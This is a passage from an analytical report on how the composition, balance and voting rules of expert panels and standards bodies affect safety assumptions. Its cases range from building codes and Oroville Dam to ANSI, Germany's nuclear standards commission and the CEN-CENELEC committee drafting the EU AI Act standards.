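The UK government accepted this in full, and its *Progress report May 2026* (2026) lists it as in progress. The government has completed the first milestone, launching a consultation on Approved Document B. It plans to publish recommendations for updating the document and to finish a wider review of building guidance, both in 2027. These milestones also appear under several recommendations about the content of the guidance, and none of these milestones concerns who sits on an advisory body. The government separately appointed six people to a panel for the wider review, according to its *Membership of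 Fundamental Review of Building Regulations Guidance*.

Recommendation 9 would broaden advisory bodies and bring in new people, but it sets no limit on financial ties. Its qualification would also allow a body to add one academic to an otherwise familiar group. The history of Class 0 supports the call for new people more than the call for academics, because BRE's own researchers had already found the problem.

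### Four reserved seats for home builders

The International Code Council, a private American organisation, publishes the International Residential Code, a model building code that many states have adopted. In 2019 the New York Times reported that a written agreement between the council and the National Association of Home Builders, a trade group, guaranteed industry representatives four of the 11 voting seats on each of two committees that approve building codes. According to the newspaper, this had helped the association prevent changes that would have made new houses more energy-efficient or better able to withstand floods, hurricanes and other disasters. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* reproduces the opening of the article.

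The association did not deny that it had the seats and said the agreement "provides builders a reasonable voice", according to DNV's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights*. Builders know what a requirement will cost and whether crews can carry it out on site. The seats are well documented, but the claim that they weakened the code is an inference by journalists and critics.

Pro Builder's *Undisclosed ICC Agreement With NAHB Allegedly Thwarts More Stringent Building Codes* (2019) reports that critics consider four of 11 votes enough to block some proposals, though four is not a majority. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If a proposal needs six votes and each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of supporting it, it will pass about 75 per cent of the time. If four members always oppose it, six of the other seven must support it, and its chance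 of passing falls to about 16 per cent. This assumes that the four vote as a bloc, which the fact that their seats are reserved does not prove.

DNV reports that the code's 2009 edition was 11 per cent more efficient than the 2006 edition, and the 2012 edition 37 per cent more efficient. The 2015 and 2018 editions brought improvements of only 1 per cent. DNV dates the agreement to 2011, just before this slowdown, so the agreement may have contributed to it. But Green Building Advisor's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Homebuilding Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes* (2019), which also draws on the newspaper's report, gives 2002 as the year the parties first signed it. If that is right, the builders already had their seats when the code made its largest gains. Both dates could be right if the parties renewed or strengthened the agreement in 2011. The 2012 edition may also have used up the cheapest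 savings, which would have slowed later progress under any committee.

Those figures concern energy bills. The proposals on floods and hurricanes matter more for safety, because they would have changed the design basis of new houses. Showing that the builders' seats decided those proposals would require the committees' votes on each one. The committees also did not fully control the code, since cities have voting rights too, which developers later disputed.

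The House Energy and Commerce Committee demanded a copy of the agreement, according to Green Builder Media's *Is this the first step toward turning over building code development*, a commentary strongly critical of the council. The council later changed its code-writing rules. Green Building Advisor's *Changes in Code Writing Rules Leave Critics Seething* quotes Christopher Perry of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, an advocacy group, who warned against letting any single interest dominate a committee. He also wanted committees to consist of members who "actively support energy efficiency and sustainability". Such a requirement may suit a committee whose stated mission is to save energy, but a panel judging how high a flood can reach would be less credible if its organisers had chosen members because they favoured a particular answer.

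### The rock beneath Oroville's spillway

The reviewers of Oroville Dam in California had many opportunities to question an assumption that others had made. The dam is the tallest in the United States, and its main spillway is a concrete chute that carries water down a hillside. The chute suffered major damage on 7 February 2017 while releasing water. On 11 February the reservoir flowed over the emergency spillway for the first time. According to the federal hydropower regulator, FERC, the water eroded the rock below badly enough to threaten the structure, and the operators lowered the reservoir.

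The regulator required the dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, to commission an independent investigation. Two professional societies recommended the six investigators at the owner's request, and the owner and the regulator accepted them. The investigators gave human factors as much attention as physical ones. They criticised the dam profession, whose practices they had to judge, even though its own societies had recommended them.

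Water entered through cracks and joints in the Oroville Dam spillway chute, and the pressure beneath the slab lifted the concrete. The investigators' summary, published in Infrastructure USA's *Oroville Dam Spillway Incident* (2018), attributes the failure to weaknesses in design and construction, poor bedrock and a deteriorated chute that the owner, regulators and the wider industry had failed to recognise and address. The blog Green Risks (2018) notes that the original geology reports had documented the poor rock well. Reviewers could therefore have questioned the foundation using existing records. The investigators still wrote that the failure, "although inevitable, was unexpected", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Final Verdict On Oroville Dam* (2018).

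A panel report published by FERC (2018) examined the regulator's annual inspections, the more detailed inspections every five years, and sessions held between 2004 and 2014 to identify ways a dam might fail. None of these reviews had led the owner to correct the weakness under the chute. In effect, the reviewers had accepted that the foundation was good enough, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

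Repeated reviews add less protection when each one relies on the last. Suppose that any review team has an even chance of noticing a weak foundation. If three teams work independently from the original records, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. If the second and third teams accept the first team's conclusion, the chance is still one in two.

The Independent Forensic Team (2018) came closest to a finding about panel membership when it called the owner "a somewhat insular organization". The team wrote that this insularity had hindered the owner from drawing on the industry's knowledge and developing the technical expertise it needed. The team also described overconfidence, cost pressures and too much reliance on regulators. These findings concern the owner's staff and culture, and they bear only indirectly on who sat on the review panels.

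The findings support bringing in outsiders, but the choice of outsiders matters. The team also faulted regulators and general industry practice, and it declined to place the blame mainly on any one group, so engineers from elsewhere in the industry might have accepted the foundation too. A geologist would have been more likely to question it, if asked to review the original reports as well as inspect the concrete.

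## Rules on who sits and how they decide

Under Recommendation 9, England's advisory bodies would take on new people "as far as possible", and the government would decide how many. Some standards bodies fix the numbers in advance by capping the seats one interest may hold, giving every country or interest group its own seats, or setting the voting threshold high enough that the other members can't overrule a united group. Other procedures change how a panel turns its members' judgments into an answer.

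### A cap on any one interest

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American National Standards and sets rules for the committees that vote on them. The historical test of balance in these rules (ANSI, 2025) is that no interest category holds more than a third of the seats on a committee for a safety-related standard, or more than half for other standards.

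An organisation can ask ANSI to approve another definition of balance in place of the cap. If a committee fails the usual test, the organisation has to look for members from other categories. ANSI also bans any interest from dominating the process through "superior leverage, strength, or representation", but it requires a test for dominance only if someone with a direct interest complains in writing.

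A member's category usually depends on the business of the employer or sponsor they represent. Organisations must consider at least three categories (producers, users and general interest) and can add others, such as consumers, insurers, regulators and testing laboratories. Interested parties can ask for the members' names, affiliations and categories.

The cap limits interests and does nothing about expertise. Four engineers from ports, four from insurers and four from regulators would satisfy it.

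### Twelve seats and one industry

The cap also depends on how the organisation defines the categories. Suppose a committee of 12 has to set the height of a sea wall.

| Category | Seats | Share | Effect of a higher wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port companies | 4 | 33% | They pay for it |
| Shipping lines | 3 | 25% | They pay higher harbour fees |
| Testing laboratories | 2 | 17% | Their main customers, the ports, pay for it |
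| Residents | 1 | 8% | Better protection |
| Insurers | 1 | 8% | Fewer claims |
| Regulators | 1 | 8% | No direct cost |

No category exceeds a third, but nine of the 12 members have a reason to prefer a low wall. If each of the nine tends to set the design flood 1 metre too low and the others have no bias, the committee's average will be 0.75 metres too low. With only four such members, it would be about 0.33 metres too low. The nine can also win a vote on their own. ANSI's example of a consensus rule requires a majority of the committee to vote and two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, to approve, which means eight votes if all 12 members vote.

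ANSI forbids organisations from creating categories to avoid the balance rule, but these three businesses really are different. Disclosure might help a little, because members must reveal funding from other entities so that the organisation can decide whether it changes their category. If the organisation counted the two laboratories as ports, the ports' share would rise to half and exceed the cap, but the shipping lines would still count separately.

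A stricter rule would put everyone who loses money from a higher wall into one category. Someone would then have to decide how indirect a loss can be and still count. Residents may pay for the wall through their taxes, and nearly everyone on a coast has a financial interest in its defences.

Two panels described earlier show what a one-third cap might have changed. By one newspaper's count, people from power companies and a subsidiary held 12 of the 41 seats on Japan's tsunami subcommittee. The cap would have allowed that 29 per cent share, although other accounts put the industry's share higher. American home builders held four of 11 seats on the housing code committees, or 36 per cent, so they would have lost one seat under the cap. In the earlier calculation, having three firm opponents instead of four raises a proposal's chance of passing from 16 to 32 per cent.

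### Seats for countries

European standards bodies recruit experts through national standards bodies, which makes it harder for one large country to write a standard around its own firms. But this does not balance interests within each country. If 30 countries each sent an engineer from their largest port company, port companies would hold every seat even though no country had more than one.

A national body can consult widely before it instructs its delegates, but a minority's views can still be lost at this stage. Suppose port companies outnumber residents two to one on every national committee, and each committee adopts its majority's position. All 30 delegates will then argue for the port companies' position, even though residents make up a third of the people consulted.

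### Committees that must be "fairly balanced"

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee that Congress creates to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions it performs, but sets no numbers for that balance. Neither the appointing authority nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the committee's advice. Agencies that create their own committees must follow these guidelines only "to the extent they are applicable", a phrase that remains in the current text published by govinfo. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that the Act never defines that extent.

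Courts have usually declined to enforce the balance requirement or have deferred heavily to the agency, because the Act gives them no way to measure balance. Agencies have also had a way around the rules on conflicts of interest. In 2004 GAO found that some had appointed experts as "representatives" of their fields, who do not go through the conflict-of-interest review that "special government employees" do. The government's ethics office agreed that a representative should speak for a group of people and generally not for a field of expertise.

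In a recent case, a court did enforce balance. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. decided to replace the 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises on who should receive which vaccines. He had called them a "rubber stamp" for industry. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled in March 2026 that Kennedy's choice of replacements had not complied with the Act. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside votes the new committee had taken, including one that downgraded hepatitis B vaccination for newborns.

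Kennedy had justified the change as a matter of independence, but Judge Murphy's criticism was largely about expertise. Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026) report in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* that Murphy found at most six of the 15 current members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. A committee that judges vaccines arguably needs more members with that experience, whatever their opinions.

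The government appealed against the block on the appointees but not against the part of the ruling that set aside the votes. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, one appeal judge complained that Murphy had not explained his legal authority for the block. The committee has not met since the ruling and has cancelled two meetings. The government says the order has left the committee without the quorum it needs to make recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines.

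### A vote packed within the rules

A balanced committee may also lose control of a standard at a later stage. The US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) arose from a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members. The association publishes the National Electrical Code, the most influential electrical code in the United States, which many states and cities adopt as law with little or no change.

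In 1980 the code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubes, known as conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to allow plastic too. A scientific reason for caution was that the plastic might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

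According to the Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the steel companies then recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote against plastic. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and staff from divisions that sold no electrical products. The companies paid more than $100,000 in membership, registration and attendance costs. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the meeting.

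The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If the 230 recruits had not voted and everyone else had voted the same way, it would have won by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had "subverted" the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it was immune because it had been trying to influence legislation through the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. The majority held that following the association's rules was not enough to make Allied's conduct lawful, because those rules had to contain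 safeguards against members with an economic interest in the result.

Neither the Court nor the vote settled whether plastic conduit was safe. The association's 1984 code allowed it in buildings of fewer than three storeys, which suggests that the worry about high-rise fires had some merit. A meeting of informed members might have reached that compromise in 1980. The recruits' votes added no information about fumes, so the old assumption remained without anyone having to defend it.

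A one-third cap on the professional panel would not have prevented this, because the steel companies won outside the panel. The association could have required members to attend several meetings before voting, but that would also have kept out people with little time or money. ANSI's requirement that participation be open, without undue financial barriers, involves the same compromise, because a rule that makes it easy for a resident to join also makes it easy for a company to enrol its sales staff.

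### How many votes it takes to block a change

A higher voting threshold makes packing harder. Germany's Nuclear Safety Standards Commission, known as the KTA, has one of the highest. According to *Recommendations and other regulations*, on the German federal and state governments' nuclear safety portal, the commission has five groups with seven votes each:

- the authorities that enforce nuclear law
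- manufacturers and developers of nuclear installations
- operators
- authorised experts and advisory organisations
- other bodies concerned with nuclear safety

Subcommittees and working parties draft the standards. The commission adopts a standard only if at least five-sixths of its members, or 30 of 35, vote for it. Any group can block a standard if all seven of its members object, because the other 28 votes are not enough.

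The table compares this with other rules, assuming that nobody abstains. The ISO example also assumes that 40 countries vote and that all of them take part in the relevant committee.

| Vote | Votes cast | Fewest votes that block | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual meeting on plastic conduit, 1980 | 784 | 392 | 50% |
| ANSI's example, committee of 12 | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| ISO final ballot | 40 | 11 | 28% |
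| German nuclear commission | 35 | 6 | 17% |

Under ANSI's cap and its example threshold, a category with four of 12 seats can't block a standard that the other eight members support, as long as everyone votes. If one supporter misses the vote, the result is seven to four, which falls short of two-thirds.

Operators and manufacturers hold 14 of the German commission's votes, but the authorities can block them from weakening a standard. The operators can likewise block the authorities from tightening one. Once a standard exists, the side that wants to keep it has the advantage, because its assumptions stay in force unless there are 30 votes to change them.

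The effect can be large even without a hostile bloc. Suppose new evidence about a hazard persuades most of the commission, so that each member independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a revision. The revision would almost certainly pass by simple majority, but under the five-sixths rule it would have about a 27 per cent chance. If each member's chance of support were 90 per cent, the revision's chance of passing under that rule would rise to 87 per cent.

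According to a background paper by Germany's environment ministry (BMU 2012), however, the commission had regularly updated its more detailed technical standards. Most of the ministry's own nuclear rules dated from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Germany was still licensing new plants, and the ministry had been trying to modernise them since 2003. A public authority can evidently let old assumptions stand without anyone vetoing a change. But the commission's regular updates are weak evidence about how it handled disputed assumptions, because most revisions of a technical standard may threaten nobody's interests.

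A standards body could reduce the advantage of old assumptions by making each one expire unless the committee votes to renew it. A bloc that wanted to keep a low design flood would then need the supermajority itself. But a small group could also block the renewal of a sound requirement, so an expiry rule would work best where a stricter default applied afterward.

### Separating advocates from evaluators

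When a panel votes on a hazard, usually only one assumption enters the standard, and the losing view has no effect on the design. The SSHAC procedure is meant to avoid this. It is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which Budnitz chaired after the dispute over earthquake estimates in the eastern United States. The procedure separates the people who argue for a model from those who evaluate all the models and those who review the evaluation. The goal is to represent the full range of views that experts can defend, including views that most of them reject.

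Applied to the sea wall, it might work like this:

1. Two advocates make their cases. An engineer argues from tide gauges that a five-metre flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. A geologist argues from the layers of sand that the chance is 1 in 300.
2. The evaluators question both and compare the evidence. An evaluator may have a favourite model but has to assess it as critically as the others.
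3. The evaluators give each model a weight. Suppose they give the engineer's 0.8 and the geologist's 0.2.
4. Reviewers who did not set the weights check whether the evaluators left out a defensible model and whether their reasons support the weights.

The average yearly chance of a five-metre flood is then

$$0.8\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}+0.2\times\frac{1}{300}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}340}.$$

If the standard requires walls to withstand any flood with a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000, this wall must withstand a five-metre flood. If the panel had voted and adopted the engineer's model, the standard would not have required the wall to withstand that flood. Japan's tsunami subcommittee in effect made a yes-or-no choice when it left out a large earthquake at the trench off Fukushima. Even a modest weight would have kept that earthquake in the calculation.

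The evaluators' backgrounds still matter. If they were all hydraulic engineers and gave the sand a weight of only 0.01, the average would fall to about 1 in 7,600 and the flood would again be left out. But the procedure requires them to publish and defend the weight, so a geologist among the reviewers could challenge it, whereas a vote to leave out the flood might record no reasons.

It is very hard to tell whether the procedure makes hazard estimates more accurate, because the events may happen once in thousands of years. Researchers could at least give the same evidence to two separate teams using the procedure and see whether their estimates differed less than those of two ordinary panels.

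Separating the roles also requires more experts. In a field with a dozen specialists, appointing three advocates, four evaluators and three reviewers would leave only two people to criticise the result from outside. The reviewers in such a small field would probably be former students or colleagues of the people they reviewed. The overlapping roles at Britain's Building Research Establishment may partly reflect how few people worked on cladding fires.

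### Weighting experts by their record

In the sea wall example, the evaluators chose the weights by judgment. The mathematician Roger Cooke's approach bases them on how well each expert answers test questions to which the organisers know the answers. If $x_i$ is expert $i$'s estimate and $s_i$ is that expert's test score, the general form of a performance-weighted estimate is

$$\hat{x}=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

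Suppose four engineers put the highest flood at 3.1 metres and a geologist puts it at 5. The plain average is 3.48 metres. If the experts are weighted by their records and the geologist scores four times as high as each engineer, she gets half the weight and the estimate rises to 4.05 metres. An outsider who would lose every vote can therefore change the estimate substantially if her record is better.

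A useful score has to reward experts for judging their own uncertainty accurately and for giving answers precise enough to use. An expert who says that every flood will be between 0 and 100 metres high will always be right, but the range is too wide to be useful. To test how well an expert judges her uncertainty, organisers can ask for ranges that she is 90 per cent sure contain the answer, and then count how often they do.

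With ten such questions, an expert who judges her uncertainty correctly has only a 0.2 per cent chance of capturing five answers or fewer in her 90 per cent ranges, so a result that poor is strong evidence of overconfidence. Smaller faults are harder to detect, because an expert whose "90 per cent" ranges contain the answer only 80 per cent of the time still has a 38 per cent chance of capturing nine or ten. Ten questions are therefore too few to rank good experts reliably.

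Ranking them wrongly has a cost. If the experts are in fact equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, a weighted average is as precise as the plain average of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

experts. With half the weight on one member and an eighth on each of the other four, this comes to 3.2. If the geologist's high score was luck, the weighting has thrown away the equivalent of almost two of the panel's five members.

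The choice of test questions is a more serious problem for safety standards. Organisers need questions with known answers, so they tend to draw on recorded events, while the panel has to judge events that may be missing from the record. An expert who relied on the Japanese tsunami method might have done very well on questions about past tsunamis and still have missed the one that flooded Fukushima Daiichi. Whoever writes the questions also partly decides whose expertise counts, since a test built from tide-gauge readings would favour the engineers over the geologist.

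To find out whether such weights improve accuracy, a researcher should calculate them from some of the test questions and check the weighted estimates on the others. Using the same questions for both would make the method look better than it is, because the weights would reflect the experts' luck on those questions. Even a good result would apply most directly to problems that resemble the test.

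Performance weighting also fits poorly with a standards body's equal votes. ANSI does not let organisations unreasonably restrict voting membership by technical qualification, and a resident who knows nothing about waves still has a legitimate view on how much flood risk to accept. A body could use performance-weighted expert estimates for the chance of a five-metre flood, then let a balanced committee vote on whether the flood wall should withstand it.

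### What participation costs

An open seat is of little use to someone who can't afford to fill it. Suppose a working group meets two days a month for two years, or 48 days in total. An extra metre of wall would cost the port company $10 million and give 50,000 residents protection worth $200 each, also $10 million in total. If an engineer's time costs $1,000 a day, the company can take part for $48,000, less than half a per cent of its potential loss. No resident would sensibly give up 48 unpaid days to protect $200. The company will fill its seat and the residents' seat may stay empty, although both sides have the same amount at stake.

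ANSI bans undue financial barriers to participation. Any fee for a procedural appeal must be reasonable, and there must be a way to request a waiver or reduction. These rules do little about the cost of members' time. A company could pay for a resident to attend, but under ANSI's rules that would make the company the resident's sponsor, and the standards body would have to consider whether the company's money changed the resident's category. Funding from the standards body or the government avoids that tie.

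The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* puts the federal cost of 1,009 US advisory committees, with 72,200 members, at about $368 million in the 2015 fiscal year, or about $364,000 a committee and $5,100 a member. Federal support staff accounted for 56 per cent of the total. Most of the members and meetings dealt with research and other grants, so a panel that drafts a technical standard could cost much more or less. The figures also leave out what employers spent on the time of staff who served. Those costs matter most for the balance of a panel, because a large company can absorb them more easily than a residents' group can.

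## Who drafts AI evaluation standards now

The cost of taking part also limits who can influence JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes the AI Act's harmonised standards. Some of these are AI evaluation standards, agreed methods or criteria for testing an AI system's capabilities, risks or safeguards. They will help determine which systems count as accurate, robust or fair enough for high-risk uses in Europe.

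### What the committee is writing

JTC 21 divides its work among five groups, which cover strategic coordination, operations, engineering, societal questions and cybersecurity. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), produced with the committee's task group on inclusiveness, describes drafts on measuring the accuracy of computer vision, the robustness of AI systems and the quality of their data. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, the quality management standard, as published and the risk management standard as still in development.

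A draft standard on bias shows how an evaluation criterion can depend on whose point of view it takes. In late 2025, according to ETUC, the draft covered "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", meaning the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. An employer might be content with a tool that marks down applicants who took time off to care for a child, but those applicants would call it biased. ETUC's description adds that the definition applies in the context of the AI Act, which may bring the applicants' interests back in. A group of providers and deployers could still easily overlook the difference between their view of bias and the applicants' view.

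The draft standard on risk management originally had an annex listing AI risks. The draft drew more than 1,300 comments, and by September 2025 the drafters had decided to move the list to a separate document, as ETUC reported. They did this to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to start on the separate document in 2026. A company that applies the main standard without the list will have to identify hazards itself, and may miss those its staff have never encountered.

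### Who joins and who votes

Experts join JTC 21 through national standards bodies, and 34 of these bodies vote on the finished standards. EU law also gives a place to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they can't vote.

ETUC represents workers. In a presentation at a CEN and CENELEC event for committee officers (2026), it said it could try to influence votes through the national bodies, but did not have an expert for each of the 34. It described its right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI. If ETUC divided this equally among 34 national committees, it would have less than €11,000 for each.

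An organisation without a vote can still influence a standard. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafted EN 18286 and is now drafting the risk management standard. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, according to the European Commission. The environmental organisation seems only to follow the work.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in AI standards for its investigation *Bias baked in*. The interviewees explained that a company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed.

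One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. If they were all presenting their employer's position, together they added little more information than one of them would have. But a chair who knows only their names and countries may think that seven countries agree.

### Two counts of the members

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21. It added people whom others clearly described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people in total and concluded that more than half came from companies or consultancies.

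| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

This list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts it at more than 300. If the committee had exactly 200 members and the 143 were all correctly classified, companies and consultancies could supply between 39 and 68 per cent of them, depending on who the missing 57 were. With 300 members, the range would be 26 to 78 per cent.

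Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, and several of its sources thought the list looked accurate. But consultants who sell advice on AI rules have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership, because they could benefit commercially. Companies could also prefer their staff not to mention theirs, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

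The Commission relies on a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group ran from 14 to 31 March 2025. ETUC (2025), which chairs the group, reported that the questionnaire asked members about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the committee's experts. The results are on the standards bodies' internal platform. ETUC's public account of the November 2025 meeting where the task group presented the results contains no figures, and neither ETUC nor the Commission says how many people answered.

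Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The membership could have changed in the meantime, but there are two simpler explanations.

The first is the category of "independents". Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants together with companies, and 65 of the 143 people on its list belong to neither group. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, and the 65 had all chosen other non-industry categories, the non-industry total would have been 72 people, or just over half. The two counts could therefore show different majorities even if they were based on the same information about each person's job.

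Some members may also have been more likely than others to answer the questionnaire. Suppose that 180 of 300 members come from industry. If a third of them answer, and 60 per cent of the other 120 do, the responses will come from 60 people in industry and 72 outside it. Industry would appear to have 45 per cent of the seats when it has 60 per cent. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it, but nobody outside the committee can check whether that happened.

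### Headcounts and drafting

Even an accurate count of JTC 21's members would reveal little about who writes the standards. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory also examined the national committees, whose positions determine the votes. Industry members were a majority on the French and British committees, and held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch one. Civil society had two of the 89 seats in Britain and 4 per cent in France.

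The result therefore depends heavily on which five experts write the first draft. If two come from consumer groups, civil society might have far more influence than its share of seats suggests. If all five work for large AI companies, having academics and officials as half the members would do little to balance the draft. The counts also classify people by employer or interest, so they don't measure breadth.

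### Confidentiality and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and received no reply. It attributes this secrecy partly to the standards bodies' code of conduct, which it quotes as committing participants not to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman quotes the code more fully, and the commitment there is narrower. It applies when people use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. This resembles a common rule for private discussions and does not obviously forbid publishing a membership list.

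In practice, people seem to read the confidentiality rules broadly. One participant from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules prevented any discussion of the committee's membership. A separate rule keeps working documents within the organisations that cooperate on the standards. The Commission also cites data protection and copyright, and suggests that anyone who wants to see the documents can join through a national body. Someone who only wants to know who drafted a standard would then have to join and accept the confidentiality rules. By contrast, ANSI's rules in the United States let interested parties ask who sits on a committee.

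Consultants' interests are even harder to identify because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, they don't have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent. Its sources suggested that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. A list of employers would name the consultancy but not the client.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, Anjinho (2025) asked to inspect documents, and the Commission let her.

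The inquiry has already changed how the Commission describes its role. In January 2025, the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice said the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it had several key responsibilities, including detailed monitoring, but still left the technical content to those bodies.

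In April 2026 the European Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusion. She narrowed her questions to transparency and asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has any legal means of making private standards bodies more open. She has since asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. She can't order the Commission to publish anything, so the result depends on whether it agrees.

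### Two meanings of "risk"

The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management duty is a more direct test of whether membership affects an assumption. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad and which the organisation judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Commission said that ISO understands risk as organisational risk, while the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

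Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 300 qualified disabled applicants a year. Correcting the fault would cost €500,000 a year, and the company expects complaints and lost sales to cost it €100,000. If it considers only the risk to its own objectives, it has a good reason not to correct the fault. The risk to applicants is that 300 people a year lose a fair chance of a job, and that harm is the same whatever the correction costs.

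An expert who served on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies inappropriately balance profit against human rights. A company with generous objectives might still correct the fault. Under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations must also assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, but they have more freedom to decide how much those effects matter.

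A second mismatch was that ISO/IEC 42001 refers to an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act refers to products, according to Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair.

### Does membership explain the difference?

Corporate Europe Observatory connects the problem to the people who wrote the international standards. A Huawei executive chaired SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Company representatives edited six of the seven international standards for which the investigators found an editor. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. The expert on both committees said that big American technology companies had pushed hard for Europe to use the standard. They had an obvious interest in this, because companies that already follow an international standard save money if Europe accepts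 it.

That evidence explains the push to use ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe better than it explains the definition. ISO and its sister body expect their standards to share a definition of risk, so a committee of trade unionists would have faced the same pressure to adopt it. SC 42 was also writing for organisations worldwide, and it finished before the EU adopted the AI Act. The same expert said that a generic management system designed before the Act "was never going to work" for this purpose.

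The expert also recalled that nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until the question arose in JTC 21, where the standards had to support a law. Many company experts work on both committees. If some of the same people accepted a definition in one committee and saw it disputed in the other, the task probably mattered more than their employers did. But JTC 21 also has more members from civil society, and one of them might have been the first to object.

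JTC 21 drafted a standard that differs from ISO/IEC 42001, even though industry was represented on the committee. The committee went through the international standard line by line, keeping what matched the Act and departing from it elsewhere. According to ETUC, the working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 in October 2025. Its members knew by then that the Commission would not accept the international standard, so the Commission's position may explain their agreement as much as the breadth of the group does.

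JTC 21's members supported a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard by 21 votes to none, with five abstentions. Under this plan, companies could use it as a general management system and use EN 18286 to meet their legal duty under the AI Act. The vote therefore doesn't show that national bodies thought organisational risk was the right concept for the Act.

On balance, the purpose of ISO/IEC 42001 explains its definition of risk better than the companies' seats do. An SC 42 with broader membership might have questioned the definition sooner, but it would probably have needed a different brief to change it. Membership may have mattered more afterwards, when an argument over whether to use the standard delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of delaying the work to keep it at the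 international level, but the group offers no direct evidence of this.

### Six late drafts and a small group

The standards bodies' original deadline was April 2025, which the Commission later extended to August 2026. In its presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee attributed the delays to the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. Commission officials mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

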